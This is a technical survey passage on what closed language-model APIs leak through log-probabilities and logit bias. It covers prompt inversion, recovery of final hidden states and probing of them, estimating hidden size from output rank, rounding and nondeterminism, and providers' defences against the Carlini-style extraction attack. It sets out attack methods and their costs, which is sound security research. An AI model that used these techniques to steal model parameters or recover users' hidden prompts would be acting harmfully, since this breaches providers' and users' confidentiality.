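Later studies have mostly used either less information than PILS or much more. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) retrained two earlier inverters for Llama 2 Chat with only 15,000 prompts from each of eight datasets. The single-distribution inverter recovered 0.05% of prompts exactly, and output2prompt recovered 4%. With 2 million prompts, the two had scored 17% and 21% on ordinary instructions, so inverting a distribution seems to require more training data than inverting text. This comparison did not include PILS, and nobody has reported how PILS performs with so few examples.

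*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) works from the text of a single reply. It trains a new model on text generated by the target model, with the tokens in reverse order, so that the new model learns to predict the previous token instead of the next. After fine-tuning on 400 real prompts, the new model scored 64.8 for "exact" recovery from a small Qwen model, compared with 25.4 for output2prompt. This score can't be the percentage of prompts recovered word for word, because each of those prompts would have a token F1 of 100, and the average token F1 was only 63.6. It therefore isn't comparable with the 51% for PILS. On replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, which PILS also targeted, the token F1 was only 12, though the test prompts were different.

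At the other extreme, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, assume that the attacker has the model's weights and its final hidden state at every position in the prompt. Each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. With GPT-2, they recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly, at about 27 seconds per token. This approach doesn't work with log-probabilities from an API, which reveal hidden states only from the last token of the prompt onwards, and only up to an unknown matrix.

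## Probing hidden states recovered from log-probabilities

A linear probe detects a single property from a hidden state, so it is much simpler than an inverter, which uses recovered hidden states to write out a whole prompt. The probe computes a score by taking a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, with learned weights, and adding a constant. To build a probe that detects wrong answers, researchers record a model's hidden state for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and adjust the probe's weights until the scores separate the two groups. Recording hidden states normally requires access to the model's weights. If recovered states work as well as true ones, a customer could probe a closed model through its API.

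### Why the unknown matrix doesn't matter

The log-ratios of d suitable tokens give the recovered state r = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix that the customer doesn't know. Every probe w on the true state has an equivalent on the recovered state, w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw, with the same score:

w′·r = w·(M⁻¹Mh) = w·h

The customer can find w′ without knowing M by training a probe on labelled recovered states. Every probe on the true states has a counterpart on the recovered ones, so the best fit gives the same scores on either set of states, as long as the training method doesn't depend on the coordinates.

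In the four-token model, the log-ratios of A and B to D recover the state (a, b) as (2a, a + b), so (2, 1) becomes (4, 3). The table gives three probes on the true state and the equivalent probes on the recovered state.

| Quantity read | Weights on true state | Weights on recovered state | Score for h = (2, 1) | Sum of squared weights, true | Sum of squared weights, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
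| a | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| b | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| a − b | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The weights in the last row match only by coincidence.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to keep a probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A common penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. On the true states in the table, the penalty is the same for reading a as for reading b. On the recovered states, it is five times as large for b as for a, so training would favour probes that rely on a.

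*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty after rescaling every entry of the hidden state to have the same spread. Rescaling log-ratios would remove differences in size, but the second log-ratio would still mix a with b. The effect should be small with tens of thousands of training sentences, as in that study. But with fewer examples than dimensions, many probes usually fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty determines which one is chosen.

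A customer can remove most of this dependence by whitening the recovered states, or transforming them so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitened recovered states differ from whitened true states only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect the penalty. But whitening requires more than d states, which can be unlabeled, and it magnifies noise in directions where the states vary little.

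Some probes involve no fitting. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, subtract the average state for wrong answers from the average state for correct ones and use the difference as the weights. Suppose this difference is (0, 1) in the four-token model. On true states the score is b, so (0, 2) scores higher than (3, 0). The difference between the recovered averages is also (0, 1), but the score is now a + b, so (3, 0) scores higher. Linear discriminant analysis, which also takes the states' correlations into account, ranks the true and recovered states in the same order.

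Recovery also changes the distances and angles between states. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but their recovered versions, (2, 1) and (0, 1), are about 63 degrees apart. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for correctness on different kinds of question were nearly perpendicular in most of their models. A customer couldn't check this on recovered states without first fitting the model's ellipsoid.

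A poor choice of tokens can make a probe very sensitive to errors in the log-ratios. In the earlier example of nearly dependent rows, the log-ratios were 2a and a + 0.01b, so a probe that reads b needs weights of −50 and 100. An error of 0.001 in the second log-ratio then changes the score by 0.1. The extra tokens that Nazir and colleagues measured make such cases less likely.

### What identical outputs imply about hidden states

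Two models could give the same outputs but compute them from different hidden states. Whether a probe that works on one must also work on the other depends on how far the outputs determine the hidden states, a property called identifiability.

Earlier theorems answer this under a "diversity condition", which requires that the hidden states for all possible texts span all d dimensions and that the differences between the rows of W do too. If two models of the same hidden size meet this condition and give identical next-token distributions after every text, an invertible linear map M connects their hidden states. Any property that a linear probe can read from one model's hidden states can then be read from the other's by a linear probe. Judging by outputs alone, Mh is as valid a representation as h.

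*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to models that have different hidden sizes or don't meet the condition. The outputs then determine only the part of the hidden state that affects them. For example, suppose we add a third number, c, to the four-token model's hidden state and give it a weight of zero for every token. c might record whether the text is true, and someone with the weights could probe it. But no customer could recover c, because it would never affect a log-probability.

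They also prove that, under suitable conditions, several kinds of linear property hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none. In one of their examples, a model has the property if a linear probe on its hidden state for a text can predict whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" if the text were followed by the question "Is the text written in English?"

The theorem requires the distributions to match exactly, including on very unlikely tokens, so it gives no reason to expect a probe trained on an open model to work on a closed model that merely writes similar text. The two models may not have the same hidden size. Nazir and colleagues' method of matching shared tokens could convert a closed model's outputs into an open model's hidden states, but it worked poorly for inverters.

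### What remains out of reach

Log-probabilities reveal only the final hidden state. The states in earlier layers pass through nonlinear steps before they affect the output, and a customer can't undo these steps without the weights. The attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others, are hidden too. Even the final state lacks the original vector's length, because normalisation removes it.

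A customer also has few ways to intervene. Researchers with an open model can add a vector to a middle layer and observe how the text changes. An API customer could imitate this only for the final hidden state h, by using logit biases. Adding a vector v to h adds Wv to the logits, so in the four-token model, adding (1, 0) to h has the same effect as biases of 1, 0, 1 and −1 on A, B, C and D. OpenAI's API allowed biases on at most 300 tokens when Carlini and colleagues studied it, so a customer could only approximate such a change for a real vocabulary. The change would also affect later steps only through the chosen token, since later positions don't use the final hidden states of earlier ones.

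Each query or generated token gives access to one hidden state, and recovering it takes about d log-probabilities. To probe an earlier position in a text, the customer can send only the text up to that position as a new prompt, since later tokens don't affect earlier states. Chat interfaces add formatting tokens after the customer's text, so the state at the end of a given word may not be available.

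### Does a probe add anything to the probabilities?

A probe on a recovered state is just a weighted sum of log-ratios:

score = w′₁(log p₁ − log pᵣ) + w′₂(log p₂ − log pᵣ) + … + constant

The probe for a − b in the table computes log p_A − log p_B, which only compares two tokens' probabilities. No probe on a recovered state can therefore find anything that the full distribution lacks. If such a probe detected wrong answers, that would be evidence of a pattern in the model's predictions, not of knowledge missing from its outputs.

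This point matters for studies such as *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). *Inside-Out* defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computations ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score based on its token probabilities. A probe on a recovered final state would count as an external score under this definition, because it uses only token probabilities.

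Sampled text and simple scores discard most of the distribution. Suppose a token's probability rises from one in 100 million to two in 100 million. Its log-probability rises by 0.69, as much as if the probability had gone from 20% to 40%. But the token would appear only once in about 50 million samples, and it would not be among the 20 most likely tokens. A probe can combine thousands of such differences, and the synonym experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests that these differences contain information about the text.

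*What do your logits know?* (2026) studies how much of the information in hidden states is preserved in the logits. Algebraically, a complete set of logits preserves everything in the final state except what changes every logit by the same amount, possibly zero. Information can still be lost in the layers before the final state, or when an API returns only a few log-probabilities.

### How much the final layer contains

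Probes for truth and correctness usually work best on middle layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), the accuracy of probes that distinguish true from false statements peaked there in every model and dataset. Armstrong and colleagues got their best results between 56% and 70% of the way through five models, although the deepest layer they tried was at 90%. (They have since retitled their paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the strong claims in the earlier version need caution.)

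The decline towards the final layer may be smaller in commercial models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that performance peaked at intermediate layers, but it fell more sharply in the later layers of base models than in those of chat models.

Combining layers can help further. *HalluTracer* (2026) averaged the scores of probes on every layer and detected false answers better than the best single layer did in all 18 conditions, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of AUC (where 50 is no better than guessing). An API customer can't combine layers. The restriction to linear probes seems to matter less. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear probes and small neural networks had nearly identical results at each layer of three models.

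Evidence on grammar is more encouraging for the final layer. Wang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested them on sentences that people had judged. On one English collection, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.81–0.82, compared with 0.68–0.70 for the sentence's average log-probability. Across the six models, the best single layer was between 31% and 63% of the way through. But when the researchers limited a probe to a small number of entries from any layer, many of the selected entries came from the last one.

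The final layer also retains much of the text's wording. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered content words almost perfectly from GPT-2's last-layer states, and most of their errors involved common function words.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) is the only one of these studies that directly tests final-layer probes on errors. It uses the last layer's state just before the model begins writing a call to an external tool, such as a banking or travel service, to predict whether the call will be wrong. The table gives the AUC under ordinary conditions, on a scale of 0 to 1.

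| Model | Final-layer probe | Average entropy of the call's tokens | Average log-probability of the call's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 |

The two output scores were also higher in all three kinds of attack the researchers tested, but after correction for multiple tests, the differences were significant only for Qwen2.5 14B in attacks that tried to override its instructions. The comparison also puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the output scores cover the whole call while the probe uses one state from before the call begins. The researchers had only 1,027 training records across all three models, fewer than the 3,584 entries in each hidden state of Qwen2.5 7B. The results therefore don't show that the final state lacks the information.

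### Comparing probes with stronger baselines

Even middle-layer probes may add little to what a customer can already see, but Gekhman and colleagues found that probes ranked answers better than three scores based on token probabilities. They used about 1,700 factual questions and 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probes' relative advantage averaged 40% across three models, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

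In one case, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first. But the researchers chose the best layer for each probe and compared the probes with single-number scores, so we don't know whether a final-layer probe would have done as well.

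*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a more demanding baseline that combined the prompt, the answer's wording and format, token scores, and the agreement between repeated samples. Adding hidden states from 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B raised the AUC by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen.

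*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper argues that refusals are different because the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its late hidden states must encode the outcome. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. A final-layer probe should therefore be more likely to predict refusals than correctness, though a customer can often recognise a refusal from its first few words.

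A probe may also succeed by detecting that a question is hard, rather than anything specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that, in standard tests, probes on a model's own states predicted its correctness no better than probes on another model's states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing answers to the same question. Once the baseline included difficulty, hidden states added little to predictions across questions early in the reasoning, but they still helped distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question.

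### An experiment on a closed model

Nobody appears to have published a test of probes on hidden states recovered from a closed model. The nearest study is *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025). It asks a model questions about its own answer, such as how confident it is, and trains linear classifiers on the top-k probabilities of the replies. This method uses the probabilities of a few likely tokens from many questions, whereas a hidden state is recovered from the log-probabilities of thousands of tokens at one position.

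A direct test could use an open model and simulate the API's rounding. Researchers would train probes on the model's true final states, the final states recovered from the rounded log-probabilities, and its best middle layer. Comparing probe performance on the true and recovered states would show how much information recovery loses. Comparing the true final states with the middle layer would show how much probes lose when only the final layer is available.

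Researchers could collect, say, 10,000 labelled answers from a closed model and recover the hidden state after each. For a hidden size of 4,096 and 100 extra tokens, the reference-token method would take about 10.5 million calls and cost about $52 at 2024 prices, plus the cost of longer prompts. If the API hid the effect of biases on log-probabilities, bisection would raise the total to about 1.1 billion calls and $5,700.

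The baselines should include the prompt and answer text, the top 20 log-probabilities, follow-up questions, and a probe on an open model's hidden states for the same text. The test set should contain correct and wrong answers to the same questions. It should also include tasks that were not in the training data, because *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2025) found that error detectors generalise only between tasks that need similar skills.

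The most informative comparison would be with a classifier trained on the top 20 log-probabilities at the same position. If the probe did better, the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens would contain useful information that the API normally hides. Otherwise, the customer could do as well with a single call instead of about a thousand.

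## Precision, nondeterminism and architectures that blur or break the rank

Rounding pushes every logit vector slightly out of the output subspace, so recorded outputs never have rank exactly d. A matrix of 5,000 rounded outputs almost always has rank 5,000, whatever the hidden size. Three things determine how clearly the singular values of the real dimensions stand out from the noise: what the server rounds, whether it answers identical requests identically, and how the model computes its logits.

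### Rounding the weights and rounding the logits

Providers often quantise models, storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. The logits still span at most d dimensions, because the quantised output matrix W has d columns. They stay in the output subspace even if the hidden state h is rounded, because Wh lies in that subspace for any h.

Carlini and colleagues compared LLaMA 7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same hidden size with the same number of queries each time. The Hugging Face software they used normally leaves the output matrix W in 16 bits, so they may have tested quantisation only in the inner layers. Algebraically, quantising W should give the same result.

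Rounding the logits themselves is different because each of the V entries gets its own error, and these errors spread across all V dimensions. Many models compute in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding changes a logit in this range by up to 0.0625. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.125/√12, or about 0.036.

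Suppose an observer collects 5,000 outputs over 100,000 tokens. If the errors are independent with typical size σ, the largest singular value of the noise is about

σ(√100,000 + √5,000) = 0.036 × (316 + 71) ≈ 14

The other noise values range down to about 9, so a real dimension with a much smaller singular value cannot be distinguished from the noise. The table gives the same calculation for other formats, again for logits between 16 and 32.

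| Format of the logits | Gap between neighbouring values | Typical error | Largest singular value of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0.0000019 | 0.00000055 | 0.0002 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 0.016 | 0.0045 | 1.7 |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.125 | 0.036 | 14 |
| FP8 (8 bits, E4M3 version) | 2 | 0.58 | 220 |

A noise level of 14 still allows very small effects to be detected. A dimension with that singular value changes a typical logit by only 0.0006, far less than the rounding error, but it can stand out because it changes all 500 million entries in one consistent pattern. More prompts also help, since doubling their number to 10,000 raises the real singular values by about 41% but the largest noise value by only 8%.

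The bias that a customer adds can make the rounding worse. If a server adds 100 to a logit of 20 in BF16, the result falls in a range where neighbouring values are 0.5 apart.

With noisy data, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values may not mark the hidden size. Ellis and colleagues found no clean break in the spectra they collected from sampled tokens. The leading values covered several orders of magnitude, and the rest were comparatively flat. They instead located the transition between two landmarks on the curve and used the point of greatest curvature between them as their estimate. This method always gives an estimate, even when there are too few tokens or prompts to recover all d dimensions, so the result can be far off.

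The hidden size can still be recovered after much coarser rounding than this. Finlayson and colleagues replaced each output with a ranking of its tokens, which discards the size of every gap between logits. The singular values still dropped sharply after entry d. They also prove that this drop should appear with enough rankings, if the logits are roughly Gaussian, have equal variances and are only weakly correlated. The output matrix is much harder to recover from rankings. Their results suggest that bringing the error close to zero would take an exponential number of samples, if it is possible at all.

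### Dimensions too weak to see

Rounding can also make the hidden size look smaller. GPT-2 Small has a hidden size of 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757. To find out why, they recorded the model's final hidden states for 10,000 queries and computed their singular values. Only 757 directions stood out. When they ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so singular values were far smaller than the others. (The paper labels the lower-precision run as 32-bit in one place and BF16 in another.)

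An outsider cannot remove the rounding noise by calculating more precisely, because the rounding happens on the provider's server. The numerical rank therefore counts only the dimensions that the model uses strongly enough to exceed that noise. Dimensions too weak to be counted seem uncommon, since the readings for the other five open models were accurate.

### Inferring the number format

Rounding also leaves a pattern that reveals the logits' numerical format. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues identify the format from the top 20 log-probabilities in a single API response.

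If a server stores logits in BF16, they can take only 65,536 values. The softmax then subtracts one constant from all of them, usually in 32-bit arithmetic, so the resulting log-probabilities are generally not BF16 values. To undo the shift, researchers search for a constant that moves every log-probability back onto a BF16 value. For example, suppose an API returns −1.012399, −2.371774 and −3.793649. Adding 3.137399 gives 2.125, 0.765625 and −0.65625, all exact BF16 values.

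The search is fast because the first log-probability must also match one of the 65,536 values, which leaves at most 65,536 constants to try. The program checks each constant against the other 19 log-probabilities, allowing for small errors from the 32-bit subtraction. It starts with the coarsest format and stops at the first one that fits. If none fits, it reports FP32.

A false match between BF16 and an 8-bit format is very unlikely, because a given BF16 value has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being a value in the coarsest 8-bit format, and all 20 values would have to match. The two common 8-bit formats are easier to confuse with each other. In simulations, the program misidentified the finer one as the coarser one 11% of the time.

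A successful search shows that the logits fit the format, but it may not identify the true constant, because more than one constant may work. In the example, adding 3.153024 also gives three exact BF16 values, each 0.015625 higher than before.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on several commercial models, using 100 prompts for each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 appeared to use FP32 logits, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use BF16. The BF16 findings are stronger, because the program also reports FP32 when it finds no pattern. Scaling BF16 logits or subtracting a repetition penalty in 32-bit arithmetic could erase the pattern and make the logits look like FP32.

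OpenAI's change from FP32 to BF16 would make the hidden size harder to measure. For logits of the same size, BF16 rounding noise is about 65,000 times as large as FP32 noise, so weak dimensions that were visible in GPT-4 might not be visible in GPT-4.1.

### Why the same request gets different outputs

Rounding is predictable if the server always does the same calculation, but most servers don't. The sum of several rounded numbers depends on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

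Each logit is a sum of thousands of products, and the inner layers contain many more such sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, examines why the order of the additions changes. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical results every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the order changes because a GPU's parallel processors finish unpredictably.

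The article identifies batching as the main cause. A server processes many customers' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the number of requests. A customer's logits therefore depend partly on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) lists the affected operations as matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and communication between GPUs.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, always with greedy decoding, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

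Numerical results also depend on the hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU. Even in FP32, none of the seven gave identical results on all three types. The differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale, roughly 10,000 times smaller than BF16 rounding noise.

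Yuan and colleagues show how numerical differences between BF16 runs can change a prediction. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave both about 46.65%. The log-ratio between the two tokens fell from 0.125 to almost exactly zero, a change of one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

### Measuring an endpoint that changes its answers

These fluctuations would hardly affect the rank if an API returned all the logits at once, since a slightly different h still gives an output in the subspace. But a customer has to assemble one output from thousands of calls, whose results may come from different hidden states.

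Suppose the four-token model's hidden state is (2, 1) in some calls and (2.1, 1) in others. The log-ratios of A, B and D to C are (−1, −2, −5) in the first case and (−1, −2.1, −5.2) in the second. Both satisfy the rule that D's value equals A's plus twice B's. A customer who takes A and B from a call of the first kind and D from a call of the second gets (−1, −2, −5.2), which breaks the rule and so lies outside the subspace.

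Each corrupted output can add one dimension to the measured hidden size, which is how Finlayson and colleagues explained their high estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. The effect depends on how much the logits fluctuate. If they typically differ by 0.1 between two versions of a 100,000-token output, and the customer takes half the tokens from each, the result lies about 16 units outside the subspace. This would look like a real dimension with FP32 logits, but it would be close to the noise level of 14 with BF16 logits.

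Finlayson and colleagues model the endpoint as choosing at random among n fixed outputs. To avoid mixing data from different outputs, they leave the two most likely tokens unbiased and combine only calls with the same gap between those tokens' log-probabilities, since biases on other tokens don't change that gap.

This leaves k − 2 places for other tokens in each call, and on average only one call in n comes from the wanted output. A full output therefore takes about nV/(k − 2) calls. With n = 4, k = 5 and a vocabulary of V = 100,000, that is about 133,000 calls instead of 25,000. The cost of finding the whole subspace rises from $512 to $2,724 at 2024 prices.

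The method has two weaknesses. In BF16, the gap between two logits between 16 and 32 is always a multiple of 0.125, so different outputs can easily share the same gap. Finlayson and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, whose logits appear to be in FP32. There may also be many more than four outputs, since the logits can change with the server's load. Chauvin and colleagues recorded GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the same one-letter prompt over two weeks and found that they fluctuated around an average.

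Averaging avoids the need to identify each version. If the customer measures every log-ratio many times, the averages approach the log-ratios for the average hidden state, which also lie in the subspace. The fluctuations can reduce the rounding error, because a logit that varies between two BF16 values has an average between them. But the random error falls only with the square root of the number of calls, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many calls. The averages would also drift if the mix of hardware or the typical load changed during the measurement.

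### Deterministic inference

Providers can prevent these fluctuations by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the fixed order increased the time for a test workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, with an average slowdown of 34%.

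These methods don't guarantee the same result on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues address this with software that fixes the order of addition and uses only operations with fully specified rounding. With it, the linear layers, including the output layer, gave identical results on all three GPU types tested, though attention and normalisation still used ordinary code. The software was 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than an earlier method that computes everything in FP32.

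Deterministic inference would make it much easier to assemble full outputs, because every call would come from the same hidden state. Rounding noise would remain, and a customer could no longer reduce it by repeating a call, since the error would be the same each time.

### How the architecture changes the count

Rounding and fluctuations only blur the drop, but some architectures move or remove it. The table assumes that the vocabulary is larger than the hidden size, except in the last row. It also assumes that the observer has full log-probabilities and has already subtracted each output's average over all tokens, which removes the softmax constant. The third column shows the count after the observer also subtracts the average output over all prompts.

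| Architecture | Dimensions | After subtracting the average output | Can an observer find the hidden size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm without biases | d | d | Yes |
| LayerNorm with its usual bias | d | d − 1 | Yes |
| RMSNorm with a bias on the logits | d + 1 | d | Yes, after the subtraction |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | No effect | No effect | Yes |
| Soft-capped logits | Up to V − 1 | Up to V − 1 | Only after undoing the cap |
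| Mixture of softmaxes | Up to V − 1 | Up to V − 1 | No |
| Nonlinear output head with inner width t, smaller than V | Up to t | Up to t | No, the count reflects t |
| Byte-level model with V below d | V − 1 | V − 1 | No |

Unlike a bias added to the logits, a bias inside the final normalisation cannot move the output out of the subspace. In the formula that Finlayson and colleagues use for ellipsoids, W multiplies this bias along with the rest of the hidden state.

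A bias on the logits is added after W, so it can point outside the space that W's outputs span. If the four-token model added 1 to D's logit, its logits would be (a, b, a + b, 1 − a). They would span three dimensions, but the difference between any two outputs would still lie in the original plane. Subtracting the average output from each one therefore brings the dimension back to two.

Carlini and colleagues used Gopher-7B, which combines RMSNorm with biases, to check that their test didn't wrongly detect LayerNorm. After the subtraction, the model's outputs spanned all d dimensions, as expected. But they already knew its hidden size. An observer who didn't could see the count fall by one with either design, from 4,096 to 4,095 with LayerNorm or from 4,097 to 4,096 with RMSNorm and a bias. To tell the two apart, the observer would have to rely on the fact that hidden sizes are usually round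 numbers.

Mixture-of-experts layers change how the model computes h, but not the final multiplication by W. Ellis and colleagues got more accurate estimates for mixture-of-experts models, with an average error of 9% compared with 23% for all models. They suggest that sending each token through only a few experts makes the dimensions appear sooner. Another possible reason is that these models often have short hidden states for their total size, and the method needs fewer samples when d is small.

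**Soft-capped logits.** Some models, including Google's Gemma 2, limit the size of each logit by replacing z with c × tanh(z/c). Gemma 2 uses c = 30 for its final logits. Small logits barely change, but 10 becomes 9.65 and 20 becomes 17.48. If the four-token model's logits for A and B were both 10, C's would be 20 before the cap, equal to their sum. After the cap, A's and B's would add up to 19.29, but C's would be only 17.48. The capped logits therefore lie on a curved surface, which can extend into many more than d dimensions, and the singular values should fall more gradually.

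An observer who knows c can reverse the formula and restore the original subspace. This requires the actual capped logits, but log-probabilities give them only up to an unknown constant. The observer would have to find that constant for each output, perhaps by testing which value brings the uncapped logits closest to a low-dimensional subspace. Chen and Gong's method of reading the constant from rounding errors could also help, if the API allowed it.

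**Mixtures of softmaxes.** Averaging several softmaxes, as Yang and colleagues did in 2017, lifts the limit on rank because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. An observer would see the measured rank keep rising with more prompts, but could not correct it by subtraction.

**Nonlinear output heads.** Carlini and colleagues describe a model that first expands the hidden state to t numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and then computes the logits with a second matrix. The logits are still linear combinations of that matrix's t columns, so if t were 8,192, an observer would measure up to 8,192 dimensions even if the hidden size were 4,096. To remove the low-rank structure completely, t must be at least about as large as the vocabulary. For 100,000 tokens, the second matrix would then need about 10 billion weights, compared with 410 million for an ordinary output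 matrix at the same hidden size.

Byte-level models predict one byte at a time, so their vocabulary has only 256 entries plus a few special symbols. If the hidden size is larger than that, the logits can usually fill the whole space, and their measured rank reflects only the vocabulary size. Finlayson and colleagues suggest such models as a way to remove the bottleneck entirely. With logit biases and the top 20 log-probabilities, a customer could recover a full distribution over 256 bytes in about 14 calls. But its 255 log-ratios could not determine a hidden state of several thousand numbers, and the output subspace could not identify a model because it would be the same for every such model.

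## API restrictions, defences and what still leaks

Byte-level vocabularies and very wide output heads would remove the low-rank structure, but changing an API is much cheaper than changing a model. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues alerted them to the attack. OpenAI stopped logit biases from affecting the log-probabilities its API returns. Carlini and colleagues report that Google also made the attack harder or more expensive, but don't describe how.

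OpenAI's change defeats the reference-token method because the customer sees the same log-probabilities with or without a logit bias. Recovery by bisection is still possible, but it is more expensive.

### What customers can see in late 2026

Papers disagree about what APIs still allow. In June 2025, Nazir and colleagues treated logit bias as available. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues wrote that most commercial providers had removed it and now returned only the chosen token's log-probability. But Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, could still get the top log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other closed models they tried either rejected the request or returned no usable values.

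Much of the disagreement comes from grouping different types of model together. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says customers must remove the settings for log-probabilities, temperature and top-p from their requests unless they turn off reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Weights & Biases, which hosts open models, lists settings for both log-probabilities and logit bias.

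| Models | Log-probabilities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI, 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None while reasoning; no such ban with reasoning off | OpenAI, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | Most likely tokens | Liao and colleagues, 2026 |
| Google's Gemini | Up to 20 per position | Dong, 2025 |
| Anthropic's Claude | None | Cai and colleagues, March 2025 |
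| Open models at Weights & Biases | Settings for chosen and top tokens | Weights & Biases |

The entries for Google and Anthropic are more than a year old, so either company may have changed its policy since. The GPT-4o entry will soon be out of date because OpenAI plans to shut down both models on 14 January 2027.

It is less clear whether logit bias is still available. OpenAI's general reference still documents it, though support varies by model. The GPT-6 guide neither lists it among the settings to remove nor confirms that the new models accept it. The Weights & Biases list has the same limitation, because an interface can include a setting that some hosted models don't support.

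Reasoning also obscures the low-rank structure. A reasoning model normally samples new intermediate text on every call, so the hidden state behind the first visible token varies even when the prompt doesn't. Over many calls, the frequencies of the visible tokens follow a mixture of softmaxes, to which the limit of d dimensions doesn't apply. Ellis and colleagues switched reasoning off in their tests so that each token came directly from the model's next-token distribution.

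### What each defence blocks

Carlini and colleagues proposed most of the defences in this table. The middle column shows what a determined customer could still do.

| Defence | What remains possible | What ordinary users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Sampling many times and reading the chosen tokens' log-probabilities | Control over word choice, and methods that imitate fine-tuning by shifting logits |
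| Offer a list of banned tokens instead | Inferring a banned token's probability from the top token's | The ability to make a token slightly more or less likely |
| Forbid biases and log-probabilities in the same call | Bisection and its faster variants | Seeing how a bias changes the probabilities |
| Add noise to the logits | Measuring the hidden size despite the noise | Accurate probabilities, and possibly text quality |
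| Limit biased calls per prompt | Measuring hidden sizes below the limit | Some privacy, because the provider must track queries |
| Detect suspicious queries | Disguising the queries | Some legitimate requests, if the detector makes mistakes |
| Add random dimensions to W | Recovering distributions and identifying the model | Very little |
| Use a wide nonlinear output head | Recovering distributions one token at a time | Speed, or a lower price |

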